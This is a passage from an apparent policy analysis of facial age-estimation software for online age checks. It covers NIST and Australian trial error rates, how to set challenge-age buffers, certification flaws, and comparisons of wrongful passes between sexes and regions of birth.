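The children in the main test should also all be within a year of the age limit: 17-year-olds for pornography, and 15-year-olds for the planned social media ban. In NIST's 2025 results, Idemia's best entry wrongly passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds but only 0.1% of 14-year-olds. In a test with equal numbers aged 14, 15, 16 and 17, the average would have been 0.8%, less than half the rate for 17-year-olds. The laboratory should test younger children too, but report their results separately. If the regulator also wants to compare groups, such as boys and girls, it will need a large sample of each.

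A small supplier might not be able to afford to recruit 3,000 teenagers of one age. A regulator could instead pay for one panel and let every company test its product on the same people, which would also make the results easier to compare.

### What the Australian trial found

The Australian government's trial of age checks had a wider aim than NIST's evaluation. It was meant to establish whether age checks could work in Australia at all, so the Age Check Certification Scheme looked at privacy, security and ease of use as well as accuracy. It accepted only products that had been demonstrated in real operating conditions, at least as prototypes. It also interviewed suppliers and compared their written claims with what their products did.

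The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) covers 13 age-estimation suppliers, nearly all of which estimate age from the face. Testers worked in schools, sent out mystery shoppers and ran the software on stored photographs. The Scheme concluded that age estimation can work in Australia and is already used effectively there.

The detailed results are much worse. The table below shows how often six suppliers' products misjudged whether someone was at least 16, with the threshold set at exactly 16.

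| True age | Tests | Wrong decisions | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25.2% admitted | 2.99 years |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38.3% admitted | 2.76 years |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59.4% admitted | 2.91 years |
| 15 | 374 | 73.3% admitted | 3.02 years |
| 16 | 770 | 13.9% blocked | 2.70 years |
| 17 | 901 | 8.7% blocked | 2.41 years |
| 18 | 1,987 | 2.4% blocked | 2.33 years |
| 21 and over | 1,321 | 1.4% blocked | 2.93 years |

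Without a buffer, the software admitted nearly three quarters of 15-year-olds and a quarter of children under 13. Some errors among 15-year-olds are unavoidable, but if the software had been equally likely to guess too high and too low, it would have put fewer than half of them at 16 or over. It must have overestimated their ages more often than not. The MAE column does not show this. MAE is almost the same for 15-year-olds as for people aged 21 and over, although the software misclassified 73% of the 15-year-olds and only 1.4% of the older group.

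Actual performance was probably worse than this table shows, because the Scheme left out two suppliers for consistently poor performance, saying that they would have skewed the results unfairly. Excluding them would be reasonable if the table were meant to show what the best products can do, but it averages the remaining six, good and bad, so it shows neither the best products nor the whole market.

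There were only 374 tests of 15-year-olds, or about 62 for each supplier. The 374 tests are enough to show that the average error rate was very high, since random variation could move 73% by only about five percentage points either way. But 62 tests are far too few to show that a supplier's product is good, because a supplier that made no errors in them could still have a true error rate of nearly 5%.

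### The trial's critics

Before the trial ended, John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, resigned from his role in it in protest. Other critics, including free speech campaigners, have since argued from the published data that no product in the trial was good enough for the under-16 ban. They cite the reports on individual suppliers, in which the share of 15-year-olds whom the software took for 16 or over in school tests ranged from 56% for Yoti to 87% for Privately, a Swiss company.

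The Scheme would presumably answer that nobody should use the software without a buffer. It suggests that for a limit of 16, wrongful passes become very rare if a service admits only people whom the software estimates to be at least 19 or 20. This is a good reply to the claim that the technology is useless. But the Scheme does not give the error rates at those thresholds, so readers cannot check how rare wrongful passes would be.

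The critics' complaint about where the data came from is harder to answer. Of the 28,514 face tests in the published data, 23,040 used stored photographs, 4,728 took place in schools and 746 were done by mystery shoppers. Yet the Age Check Certification Scheme says most of the samples in its performance analysis came from schools. That cannot be right for its table on the age limit of 13, where 5,380 tests, more than a third of the total, were of people aged 19 or over.

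Software may perform better on stored photographs than on pupils holding a tablet in a classroom. For under-18s in the trial, the critics found a lower mean absolute error on the photographs than in schools. The origin of the photographs is also unclear. If they came from a public collection, suppliers might have trained their models on them. NIST prevents this by keeping its photographs secret.

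The report also contains careless mistakes. It gives the total number of face tests as 27,457 in one place and 28,514 in another. In the text, 8.5% of 16-year-olds and 2.6% of 17-year-olds are wrongly blocked at the 16 limit, but in the table the figures are 13.9% and 8.7%. These errors don't show that the measurements are wrong, but a government should have had them corrected before relying on the report.

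Some critics want the whole report withdrawn, which seems excessive. Its tables are among the few public figures on how face estimation performs on children near an age limit of 16, and the critics themselves depend on data the Scheme released. The results support using face estimation as one step in a process with a buffer and a good second check, but they don't support the report's more optimistic opening summary.

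### What laboratory photographs leave out

NIST's photographs differ from what a website receives. Officials took almost all of them, and the people in them had little reason to look older. Hanaoka and colleagues exclude disguises, make-up and attempts to fool the camera, as well as live sessions, in which someone who fails can move closer to a lamp and try again. NIST has begun to study part of this problem by measuring how much the estimated age changes from one frame to the next in videos of 482 people.

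Picture quality can have a large effect on accuracy. In October 2024, Yoti's software wrongly passed 7.2% of 17-year-olds in the application photographs but 19.0% in the border photographs, which officers take with a webcam. A regulator can't allow for bad cameras by adjusting every laboratory result by a fixed amount, because the effect differs between products. In the first round, the French company Unissey's software did better on the border photographs, with 13.0% wrongly passed compared with 19.1% in the application set. Regulators therefore need tests on ordinary phones to find out how a product performs on them. Most phones take much sharper pictures than the small images in NIST's sets, so some products might do better in real use than in the laboratory.

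Some software also gives no estimate for difficult pictures. Jumio's entry returned nothing for 4.3% of the border photographs of 18- to 24-year-olds, while most of its competitors processed almost all of them. A product that skips the hardest cases can appear more accurate than it is, and on a live site those users would all need a second check. Test results should therefore include how often the software gives no estimate.

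The people in the photographs may not resemble a site's visitors. The largest set of photographs is of visa applicants in Mexico, and the Challenge 25 figure gives equal weight to people born in different regions, such as West Africa and Eastern Europe. Equal weighting helps detect unequal treatment, but the figure for British 17-year-olds could be higher or lower.

### What a certificate shows

NIST does not certify products. It says in its reports that naming a product does not imply a recommendation, and it leaves the choice of threshold to others. Many of the algorithms it tests are prototypes that customers may not be able to buy. A high ranking is evidence that a company can build good software, but it doesn't show that a particular website uses that software.

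At best, a certificate from a test house such as the Age Check Certification Scheme shows that an independent body tested one version of a product in stated conditions and that the product met a stated requirement. Its value depends on the requirement, and the Australian trial shows how easily a requirement can sound reasonable but be flawed.

The trial treats 95% accuracy as the level needed for certification. For people old enough to enter, it measures accuracy as the share the software lets in. With the age limit set at 13, the products reached 95% only for people whose true age was 16 or over. The Scheme concludes that a service would need to admit only people the software *estimates* to be at least 16, but this confuses true age with estimated age. A higher threshold would block more 13-, 14- and 15-year-olds, so accuracy for them would fall even further below 95%.

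Raising the threshold would let fewer underage people through, but the share of eligible people who get in does not measure that improvement. A sensible certificate would cap wrongful passes among people just under the age limit.

The Scheme also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money by certifying age checks and the suppliers in the trial were its customers or might become customers. This doesn't mean it favoured them, and it published figures that embarrass several of them. But a regulator should want somebody with no such ties to repeat the most important tests.

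A certificate can also go out of date quickly. Dermalog's first entry in the table from Hanaoka and colleagues wrongly passed 13.4% of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25, and its second, newer entry wrongly passed 15.2%. By May 2026, the company had the best result of any supplier, at 1.7%. A certificate that named only the company would have covered all three versions. Certificates should identify the exact version, the number of people tested at each true age, the threshold, the type of camera and both error rates with their margins of error. A retrained model should have to be tested again.

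## Setting the buffer age

After a laboratory measures a face estimator's errors, a website must choose a challenge age above the legal age. A wider buffer between the two keeps out more children but sends more adults to the fallback, a second check that usually requires an identity document. A simple formula roughly estimates how many.

### The formula

Suppose the software's estimate equals the person's true age plus two kinds of error:

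estimate = *a* + *b* + *e*

Here *a* is the true age in years and *b* is the bias, the average amount by which the software guesses too high (or too low, if *b* is negative). The random error *e* varies from person to person and averages zero. Assume that it follows a bell curve, or normal distribution, with a standard deviation of σ (sigma) years, so that about two thirds of the random errors are smaller than σ in either direction. If the challenge age is *c*, the chance that the person passes is

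1 − Φ((*c* − *a* − *b*)/σ).

The fraction (*c* − *a* − *b*)/σ is the random error needed to reach the challenge age, in standard deviations. Φ (phi) is the share of a bell curve below that point, so 1 − Φ is the share above it.

Suppose the software has no bias and a σ of 2.5 years, which corresponds to a mean absolute error (MAE) of about two years. If the challenge age is 21, someone aged 17 and a half passes only if the software overestimates their age by at least 3.5 years. That is 1.4 standard deviations, and Φ(1.4) is 0.92, so the chance of passing is about 8%. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

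| True age | Outcome | Challenge age 18 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5 | Wrongly passes | 27% | 8% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 17.5 | Wrongly passes | 42% | 16% | 8% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 18.5 | Goes to the fallback | 42% | 73% | 84% | 96% | 99.5% |
| 22.5 | Goes to the fallback | 4% | 16% | 27% | 58% | 84% |
| 26.5 | Goes to the fallback | 0.03% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 8% | 27% |
| 30.5 | Goes to the fallback | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

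Without a buffer, 42% of people aged 17 and a half get in. A challenge age of 21 reduces this to 8%, and 25 reduces it to 0.1%. But raising the challenge age from 21 to 25 also raises a 22-and-a-half-year-old's chance of needing the fallback from 27% to 84%. People who have just turned 18 nearly always need the fallback, because the software cannot tell most of them from 17-year-olds. The choice of challenge age makes little difference to adults over 30.

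These results depend heavily on *b* and σ. If the software overestimates age by two years on average, the effect is the same as lowering the challenge age by two years. With a challenge age of 21, 27% of people aged 17 and a half then pass, instead of 8%. Bias can also differ between groups, so the same buffer may protect boys better than girls. If σ is 3.5 years instead of 2.5, the share who pass with a challenge age of 25 rises from 0.1% to 1.6%.

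A regulator can also run the formula backwards, starting with the share of children it is willing to let through:

*c* = *a* + *b* + *z*σ

*z* is 1.28 if the regulator will accept 10% of people of a given underage age passing the check, 1.64 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%. For only 1% of people aged 17 and a half to pass, the challenge age must be 17.5 + 0 + 2.33 × 2.5, or about 23.3.

### Why real buffers need to be larger

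Real errors do not follow a bell curve. Hanaoka and colleagues worked out the challenge age that each of 33 entries in NIST's evaluation needed to keep wrongful passes among 17-year-olds below a given level. The table compares their results with the formula.

| Wrongful passes allowed | Formula, σ = 2.5 | Best entry | Yoti's latest entry | Worst entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.7 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
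| 5% | 21.6 | 23 | 26 | 32 |
| 1% | 23.3 | 26 | 30 | 36 |

Part of the gap is because most of these products have a larger average error than the hypothetical one. But even Regula's software, whose MAE was only 2.2 years for people aged 18 to 24, needed a challenge age of 26 to meet the 1% limit. That is about two years higher than it would need if its errors followed a bell curve with no bias.

One likely reason is that the software consistently overestimates some people's ages. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, and Hanaoka and colleagues ran the software on 1,991 of his pictures. It overestimated his age in nearly all of them, often by around five years, and nobody knows why. A 17-year-old whose age it overestimated by that much would get an estimate of about 22 day after day, so a challenge age of 21 would do little to stop her.

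A regulator should therefore use the formula to understand the tradeoff and measured rates to set the buffer. For each true age, the laboratory would record the share of people the software estimates to be at least 18, at least 19, and so on up to 30 or more. The regulator would then find the lowest challenge age at which the share of 17-year-olds who pass, including its margin of error, stays within the limit. The same results would show how many adults need the fallback. At a challenge age of 25, for example, Yoti's latest entry would send 91% of 18-year-olds and 76% of 20-year-olds to the fallback.

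The regulator would have to repeat this for every product. If it instead required a challenge age of 26 for all of them, the best software would let through about 1% of 17-year-olds and Yoti's about 5%. A limit on the share of 17-year-olds who pass would hold every site to the same standard. It would also reward sites with better software, because they could use a lower challenge age and inconvenience fewer customers.

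### Why a limit of 16 is harder

The planned British social media ban would have to keep out 15-year-olds. With the same imaginary software, someone aged 15 and a half would have a 1% chance of passing if the challenge age were about 21.3 (15.5 + 5.8).

| Challenge age | Aged 15.5, wrongly passes | Just turned 17, goes to the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 42% | 34% |
| 18 | 16% | 66% |
| 20 | 4% | 88% |
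| 21.3 | 1% | 96% |

The arithmetic is the same as for a limit of 18, but the consequences are worse because 16- and 17-year-olds are less likely than new adults to have a document they can use for the fallback check.

Measured rates make the problem worse. In the results from Hanaoka and colleagues, the best entry needed a challenge age of 23 to keep wrongful passes among 15-year-olds below 1%, and Yoti's latest entry needed 27. A regulator also cannot take a buffer that works at 18 and move it down by two years, because Hanaoka and colleagues found that error rates stay only roughly the same when the true age and the challenge age move together. For instance, Idemia's latest entry estimated 1.9% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or over, but 3.3% of 20-year-olds to be 28 or over.

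Better software is unlikely to solve this soon. σ would have to fall to about 0.65 years for half of new 17-year-olds to pass while only 1% of those aged 15 and a half do. That means an average error of about six months, less than half that of the best systems in the Australian trial. A regulator could instead accept more wrongful passes, but even at a rate of 10%, three quarters of new 17-year-olds would still go to the fallback under the formula.

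Face estimation is still useful at this limit because it lets most adults over about 25 avoid showing a document. But for 16- and 17-year-olds, the fallback is in effect the main check, and a regulator should judge it as such.

### Choosing the buffer

The regulator first has to decide how many underage users may get in altogether: the error budget. Part of it has to cover children who get past the fallback. If the budget is *B* and the fallback wrongly clears a share *d* of the children who reach it, the face check may wrongly clear at most

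(*B* − *d*)/(1 − *d*).

If the budget is 2% and the fallback document check wrongly clears 1% of the children sent to it, about 1% is left for the face check. The challenge age would then be 23.3 by the formula, or 26 with the best software in NIST's results. If the fallback wrongly clears 3%, no buffer can meet a 2% budget, because raising the challenge age would send more children to a document check that is too weak.

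The number of adults a given buffer inconveniences depends on the ages of a site's visitors. The table compares two hypothetical sites, each with 1,000 adult visitors and 50 teenagers aged 17.5 who try to get in. On the younger site, 600 adults are aged 20.5, 300 are 26.5 and 100 are 35.5. On the older site, 100 are 20.5, 300 are 26.5 and 600 are 35.5. The software again has no bias and a σ of 2.5 years.

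| Challenge age | Teenagers past the face check, out of 50 | Adults sent to the fallback, younger site | Adults sent to the fallback, older site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4.0 | 352 | 62 |
| 23 | 0.7 | 529 | 108 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 661 | 179 |

On the site with older users, raising the buffer age from 21 to 23 sends about 14 more adults to the fallback for each extra teenager the face check stops. Raising it from 23 to 25 sends about 112 more. On the site with younger users, the figures are 53 and 210. So the first few years of buffer provide most of the benefit, but a student dating app has to send many more adults to the fallback for each extra teenager stopped than a site with middle-aged customers does.

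The fallback itself is fairly cheap to provide. Ofcom had estimated that age checks would cost services between 5p and 30p each, and the services it sampled mostly reported prices near the bottom of that range. A few social media companies paid slightly more than 30p for photo-ID matching. Even at 30p, raising the challenge age from 21 to 25 would cost the younger site about £93 per 1,000 adults and the older site £35. Services that explained their choice of method to Ofcom generally did not give cost as the main reason.

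Losing customers would probably cost more. If one in five adults sent to the fallback gives up, the younger site loses 70 of its 1,000 visitors at a challenge age of 21 and 132 at 25. This is a strong reason for a site to prefer a small buffer, and for a regulator not to leave the choice to the site. But the adults who give up also lose access to legal material, some of them because they have no suitable document. The regulator has to weigh that loss too, because if it considered only the children, it would set the challenge age at 40.

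Hanaoka and colleagues suggest a way to combine the ages of likely users into one number, which they call ineffectiveness:

Σ(*w*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ × FPRᵢ) / Σ(*w*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ)

The sums run over every age *i* below the legal limit. The weight *w*ᵢ is the share of the population who are that age, *p*ᵢ is the probability that someone of that age would try to get in, and FPRᵢ is the share of them who would pass. Hanaoka and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that 60% of 17-year-olds and 1.1% of 13-year-olds would try. They stress that a local analyst should replace these guesses with better figures.

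The idea is sensible, but the published results appear to contain a mistake. The formula given for *p*ᵢ is backwards, so the youngest children count most when they should count least. Applying it to the published error rates at each age reproduces the published table. For Yoti's latest entry at a challenge age of 25, the reported ineffectiveness is 1.6%. With the weights described in the text, and equal numbers of children at each age from 14 to 17, it is about 5.4%. Anyone who used the published table to choose a buffer would probably make it too small.

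Hanaoka and colleagues calculate a similar average for adults, called inconvenience, which gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71. By this measure, Yoti's latest entry inconveniences only 9.2% of adults at a challenge age of 25. That may be about right for a site whose visitors are spread evenly over those ages, but it is far too low for a site full of 20-year-olds, three quarters of whom would need the fallback. Hanaoka and colleagues also consider giving less weight to adults younger than the challenge age, who might expect to be challenged, but reject this because the challenge exists only to make up for the technology's errors. They are right, because a 19-year-old is as entitled to use the site as a 50-year-old.

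### What services use

Of the 29 services in Ofcom's 2026 sample that used face estimation, 19 had a challenge age. These ranged from 20 to 25, and 21 was the most common. The other ten had none, although setting one is among the plainest steps in the guidance and these services had strong reason to follow it. The sample does not represent the whole market.

A challenge age of 21 also looks too low. All 33 entries tested by Hanaoka and colleagues wrongly passed at least 10% of 17-year-olds at that setting. Newer software and sharper pictures may reduce that share, but reaching 1% or 2% would take a large improvement.

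Two pornography services told Ofcom that they used face estimation from several suppliers without a challenge age. One described a product as a "no threshold model". The other said its product had no predefined challenge age and used "a multi-layer AI model to determine age", which returned a yes or no for whatever age local law required.

Ofcom said it was concerned that the services had no challenge age and urged them to introduce one. It added that the service, not the supplier, is responsible for configuring the product properly. If a challenge age is not technically feasible, the service has to show that it has another way to make wrongful passes less likely.

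It is misleading to say that software that answers yes or no has "no threshold", because its answer must change somewhere, even if the customer can't see where. Its developer may have trained it to answer yes only when it is very confident, which would work much like a buffer. Or it may answer yes whenever the person is slightly more likely than not to be at least 18, in which case many 17-year-olds will get in. To find out which, the regulator should test what share of 17-year-olds get a yes, and apply the same limit as for any other product.

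NIST lets developers submit a yes-or-no function as well as an age estimator, but Hanaoka and colleagues found no evidence that the yes-or-no functions were more accurate. Several of these functions just estimated the person's age and compared it with the limit.

Unissey's yes-or-no function, one of the exceptions, required an estimate above 25, whereas the test counted estimates of 25 or over. Because the software estimates ages in whole years, its challenge age was effectively 26. Among 14- to 17-year-olds in the immigration application photographs, this reduced the share who passed from 10.7% to 6.1% for boys and from 12.7% to 7.4% for girls. A standard should therefore specify whether someone estimated at exactly the challenge age passes.

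### Shop rules and official advice

Challenge 25 in British shops is the model for Ofcom's approach, and Hanaoka and colleagues describe its seven-year gap as conventional for a limit of 18. But the rule was designed for shop assistants' judgement, so it isn't evidence of how far software misjudges ages from faces. A threshold of 25 happens to work fairly well with the best products, but more than half of 17-year-olds would pass with the worst product in NIST's results.

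The fallback ID check is also more intrusive online. A shop assistant glances at a driving licence and hands it back, but a website may ask for a photograph of the licence and a picture of the customer's face, which is a lot to ask of someone visiting a pornography site. This favours a smaller buffer online. But a website can buy software with measured error rates and set the challenge age accordingly, while a shop can rarely find out how often its staff misjudge 17-year-olds.

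The Age Check Certification Scheme recommends smaller buffers in its report on the Australian trial. It gives the example of a service for over-18s that admits anyone estimated at 21 or over, refuses anyone estimated at under 15, and asks everyone in between for more evidence. In its view, wrongful passes "tend to zero" at an estimated age of 16 for a limit of 13, at 19 or 20 for a limit of 16, and at 21 or 22 for a limit of 18.

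The trial's own results don't support this. The formula can roughly estimate the error rates that the Scheme left out. With the threshold at 16, the software admitted 73.3% of 15-year-olds, and its errors for them had a standard deviation of 2.9 years. For someone aged 15 and a half, these two figures imply a bias of about 2.3 years. They also imply an MAE of 3.0 years, matching the trial's result, so the bell curve seems to fit reasonably well. At a challenge age of 19, the same software would still admit about 34% of 15-year-olds, and at 20 about 23%. These estimates are for six products taken together. The best of them would do better, but a service that followed the advice with a typical product could admit many children.

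In the Scheme's results for an age limit of 13, systems admitted 46.9% of 11-year-olds and 62.9% of 12-year-olds, although the Scheme also writes that systems reliably reject both ages at that limit.

Refusing everyone whose estimated age falls below a lower cut-off creates a separate risk of turning away adults. With no bias and a σ of 2.5 years, about 8% of people aged 18 and a half would get an estimate under 15, and the service in the Scheme's example would refuse them without a chance to prove their age. Outright refusal does prevent a child who looks 12 from trying a parent's passport. A service that wants this protection should set the cut-off much lower than 15, or let people appeal.

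The Scheme found that few suppliers gave websites clear guidance on how large a buffer should be for different levels of risk, or on when to ask for an identity document. Only six suppliers let customers set their own buffer, and some customers did not know how to adjust the settings.

Germany's KJM, which already assesses products one at a time, could attach a challenge age to each version it approves, based on that version's measured error rates. Ofcom could publish the lowest challenge age at which each tested version meets its limit, without approving products. A small website would then only have to look up the number, and a supplier that improved its software could ask for a new test and a lower challenge age.

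## Comparing errors between groups of people

A face check can let through only 1% of 17-year-olds overall and still let through many more girls than boys, or more teenagers of one ethnicity than another. In its fairness criterion, Ofcom tells services to compare results between such groups but doesn't say how large a difference is acceptable.

### How errors can differ

Software may overestimate ages in one group but not another, or its errors may be more scattered in one group, and even small differences matter. The table uses the imaginary software from the previous section, with a challenge age of 21.

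| The software's errors for the group | Aged 17.5, wrongly passes | Aged 22.5, goes to the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| No bias, σ of 2.5 years | 8% | 27% |
| One year too high on average, σ of 2.5 years | 16% | 16% |
| One year too low on average, σ of 2.5 years | 4% | 42% |
| No bias, σ of 3.5 years | 16% | 33% |

If the software overestimates a group's ages by one year on average, twice as many of its 17-and-a-half-year-olds get in. Fewer of the group's adults have to show a document, so overestimating female ages is bad for girls but convenient for women. A wider spread in the estimates lets in more minors and also makes more adults show a document.

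The software may also fail to produce an estimate for one group more often than for another. Hanaoka and colleagues note that skin tone affects how often face recognition software misses a match, because of difficulties with photography. A dim bedroom could cause similar problems for age estimation. If the software returns no estimate for 10% of one group and 1% of another, 40-year-olds in the first group are ten times as likely to need the fallback, even if the software never mistakes a 40-year-old for a child.

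Groups can also differ in their access to the fallback. Suppose 27% of young adults in each of two groups are sent to a document check, but 5% of the first group and 15% of the second have no suitable document. If having a document is unrelated to how old someone looks, the site shuts out about 1.4% of the first group and 4% of the second. A comparison of the face software alone would show no difference between the groups.

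### Results by sex and region of birth

In the results from Hanaoka and colleagues, updated to August 2025, 30 of the 33 entries were more likely to misclassify girls aged 14 to 17 as 25 or over than boys of the same ages. For about two thirds of the entries, the girls' rate was at least double the boys'. Yoti's latest entry wrongly passed 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys. Girls' earlier puberty and make-up may both contribute. The mix of ages may have differed slightly between the girls and boys, but the figures for 17-year-olds alone show a similar pattern.

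The differences are larger when people are also grouped by where they were born. The table shows the share of 17-year-olds in the US immigration office photographs who passed at a challenge age of 25. The last column is a measure of inequality between the 12 groups, explained below.

| Entry | Average of 12 groups | Highest group | Lowest group | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, second | 1.9% | 7% (West African girls) | 0% (East African boys) | 0.55 |
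| Cyberlink, second | 4.7% | 12% (West African girls) | 2% (Eastern European boys) | 0.34 |
| Innovatrics, second | 4.8% | 22% (West African girls) | 0% (Eastern European boys) | 0.71 |
| Dermalog, second | 15.2% | 31% (Eastern European girls) | 5% (West African boys) | 0.39 |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 52.2% | 68% (South Asian boys) | 34% (East Asian boys) | 0.13 |

Idemia's average error rate would meet a 2% limit, but its software let through about 7% of girls born in West Africa. Cyberlink and Innovatrics have almost the same average, but girls born in West Africa were nearly twice as likely to get past Innovatrics' software as Cyberlink's. A regulator that looked only at NIST's headline figure would miss these differences.

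A regulator also can't assume that the same group is always the least protected. Dermalog's software did worst with girls from Eastern Europe. Neurotechnology's second entry wrongly passed 37% of East Asian boys but only 8% of East African girls. Singal reports that products rank differently depending on the demographic group.

Which sex has the higher error rate can depend on the camera. With the immigration office photographs, software from the Portuguese company Youverse wrongly passed 2.6% of boys aged 14 to 17 and 5.1% of girls. With the poorer border photographs, it passed 24.8% of boys and 14.3% of girls. A supplier that corrected the bias against girls by testing only on good photographs might leave boys with cheap webcams worse protected.

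Most of these groups are small. If the published margins of error are 95% intervals, they imply that eight of the 12 groups contained only about 300 to 450 17-year-olds each, compared with about 2,000 in each of the two East Asian groups. These samples are large enough to establish the largest differences. Even with a margin of about four percentage points, the figure for West African girls with Innovatrics' software is clearly far above the average. But a zero in the table does not show that the true error rate is zero.

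Newer products may have smaller differences in error between groups. Biometric Update reports that these differences were falling in NIST's May 2026 update, in which Innovatrics and Cognitec both reduced their average error for East African women. According to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*, ROC's February 2026 entry had the lowest mean absolute error (MAE) for people from West Africa, at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men. These results are encouraging, but MAE doesn't measure how many West African girls would pass an age check.

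Large differences between the sexes remain, at least for adults. In the May update, Entrust's Onfido software wrongly blocked 12.8% of men and 6.0% of women.

### Why skin tone is harder to study

NIST uses region of birth as a substitute for ethnicity, which its records don't reliably include. Hanaoka and colleagues group 34 countries into six regions and leave out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, such as Britain, France and the United States. This makes the groups more distinct, but the results don't directly cover British teenagers of Caribbean or mixed heritage. Someone born in Lagos may also differ from someone born in London to Nigerian parents in ways that affect the software's results.

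Hanaoka and colleagues reject the Fitzpatrick scale, which many AI researchers use to classify skin tone. Dermatologists designed it to describe how easily skin burns, and it measures pigmentation poorly. A person's rating on the scale is also hard to judge from a photograph, because the result depends on the lighting and camera. They object mainly because software can respond to many features besides skin tone, such as the shape of the jaw or cheekbones.

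Skin tone alone cannot explain why software misjudges someone's age, but a regulator may still want to know whether people with dark skin get worse results, whatever the cause. A laboratory that recruits volunteers could measure their skin tone with an instrument instead of guessing it from photographs, and report error rates for each range of skin tones.

The Australian trial provides only general findings. In its summary, the Age Check Certification Scheme reports that systems generally performed well across groups, but that some were less accurate for older adults, "non-Caucasian users" and female-presenting people near an age limit. It also found that Indigenous Australians were underrepresented in training data, which suppliers promised to address.

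"Less accurate" is too vague for a regulator to act on. Lower accuracy for older adults hardly matters if the software estimates a 65-year-old's age as 55. For girls near an age limit, the regulator needs to know whether the estimates are too high, which would let more of them in, or too low. The term "non-Caucasian" also combines Indigenous, East Asian and African Australians, although NIST's results show that the software's errors can differ greatly between such groups.

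### Choosing a fairness test

A regulator could require every group to have the same rate of wrongful passes, or the same rate of wrongful blocks. It could instead limit the ratio between the highest and lowest rates, or set a maximum error rate that no group may exceed.

Equalising both kinds of error across groups is often impossible. Suppose the software's age estimates are unbiased for two groups but have a σ of 2.5 years for the first and 3.5 for the second. If the challenge age is 21 for the first group, 8% of its 17.5-year-olds pass. The second group would need a challenge age of 22.4 for the same pass rate, but 49% of its 22.5-year-olds would then go to the fallback, compared with 27% in the first group. A challenge age of 20.4 would equalise the fallback rates, but 20% of the second group's 17.5-year-olds would pass. Changing the first group's challenge age as well would not make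 it possible to equalise both errors at these two ages.

If the groups differ only in bias, giving each group its own challenge age removes the conflict. When the software overestimates one group's ages by a year, raising that group's challenge age by a year makes both error rates equal across the groups. Bias is easier to correct than spread, at least mathematically.

Limiting the ratio between groups can reward bad products. NIST's measure of inequality has the same weakness. It uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

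G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*M*(*M* − 1)μ)

Here *M* is the number of groups, *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the error rates of two of them, and μ is the average rate. The result is half the average difference between two groups, divided by the average error rate. On its results page for Cognitec's software, NIST (2026) describes lower values as more equitable.

By this measure, the Chinese company Hangzhuo AIlu has the fairest product in the table above and Innovatrics the least fair, even though Innovatrics' software protected all 12 groups better than Hangzhuo AIlu's did. Hangzhuo AIlu's software has a low Gini because it failed to stop at least a third of 17-year-olds in every group. "Error parity", which Ofcom suggests services consider, would also favour Hangzhuo AIlu's product if a regulator treated it as a pass mark. The Gini is also unreliable when error rates are very low, because one or two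 extra mistakes in a small group can change it a lot.

A maximum rate of wrongful passes for every group is a better requirement. A supplier can't meet it by making the software worse for boys, or by offsetting poor protection for West African girls with good results for other groups. It still allows some inequality, because a product with a 2% limit could wrongly pass 1.9% of girls and 0.1% of boys. The regulator could ask suppliers to explain such large ratios without automatically failing the product, since both groups would be better protected than they are by most current software.

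The regulator should also limit how many adults in each group fail the whole process, including the fallback. If the fallback is showing a driving licence, it is a nuisance for adults who have one, but those who don't may lose access altogether.

A fairness rule should not set different limits for different groups just because some children are less likely to try to get in. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest that a local analyst could give errors on girls less weight if girls made fewer attempts. That would help to predict how many children a pornography site admits, but a girl who does try would get less protection merely because other girls don't.

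### How many people each group needs

To find out whether one group has twice the error rate of another, a laboratory needs enough people in both. If the two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an average of *p̄*, the number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of reporting one when the groups are the same.

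| Lower error rate | Doubled rate | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |

Unfairness becomes harder to detect as products improve, because errors become rarer. With 350 people in each group, a laboratory could reliably detect that one group's error rate was twice another's only if the lower rate was about 6% or more. If a product wrongly passed 1% of 17-year-olds in one group, testing 12 groups for the same twofold difference would require about 28,000 17-year-olds in total.

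Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. Twelve groups make 66 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would flag about three even if the software treated everyone equally. A stricter test can reduce the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%, but the laboratory would need more than 5,000 people in each group to detect a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%.

Setting a limit for every group creates a similar problem. A product with a true error rate of 0.5% would have a 92% chance of passing the 3,000-person test proposed earlier for a 1% limit. If it had to pass that test separately in 12 groups, it would pass all 12 only a little over a third of the time. The regulator could let suppliers repeat the test with new people in any group where their product narrowly failed, as long as the regulator combined the results of both tests and adjusted the pass mark to account for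 the second attempt.

Few regulators will be able to recruit this many teenagers. A sensible compromise is to start with a few broad groups, chosen before anyone sees the results, and recruit more people in any group whose first results look bad. NIST's large photograph collections can help identify those groups, but they are less useful for groups NIST does not separate, such as people whose medical conditions make them look older or younger than they are.

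### Reducing the differences

A supplier can retrain its model, for example with more photographs of the people it misjudges. Successive entries in NIST's evaluation show that error rates can fall or rise sharply between versions. Neurotechnology's first entry wrongly passed 76% of 17-year-old boys from East Africa and 84% of those from West Africa. Its second, submitted nine months later, wrongly passed 12% and 10%, but the rate for East Asian boys stayed almost the same, at 37%. Between Dermalog's first and second entries, the rate for East Asian girls rose from 14% to 29%. A supplier should repeat the whole comparison after retraining, including for groups that had good results before.

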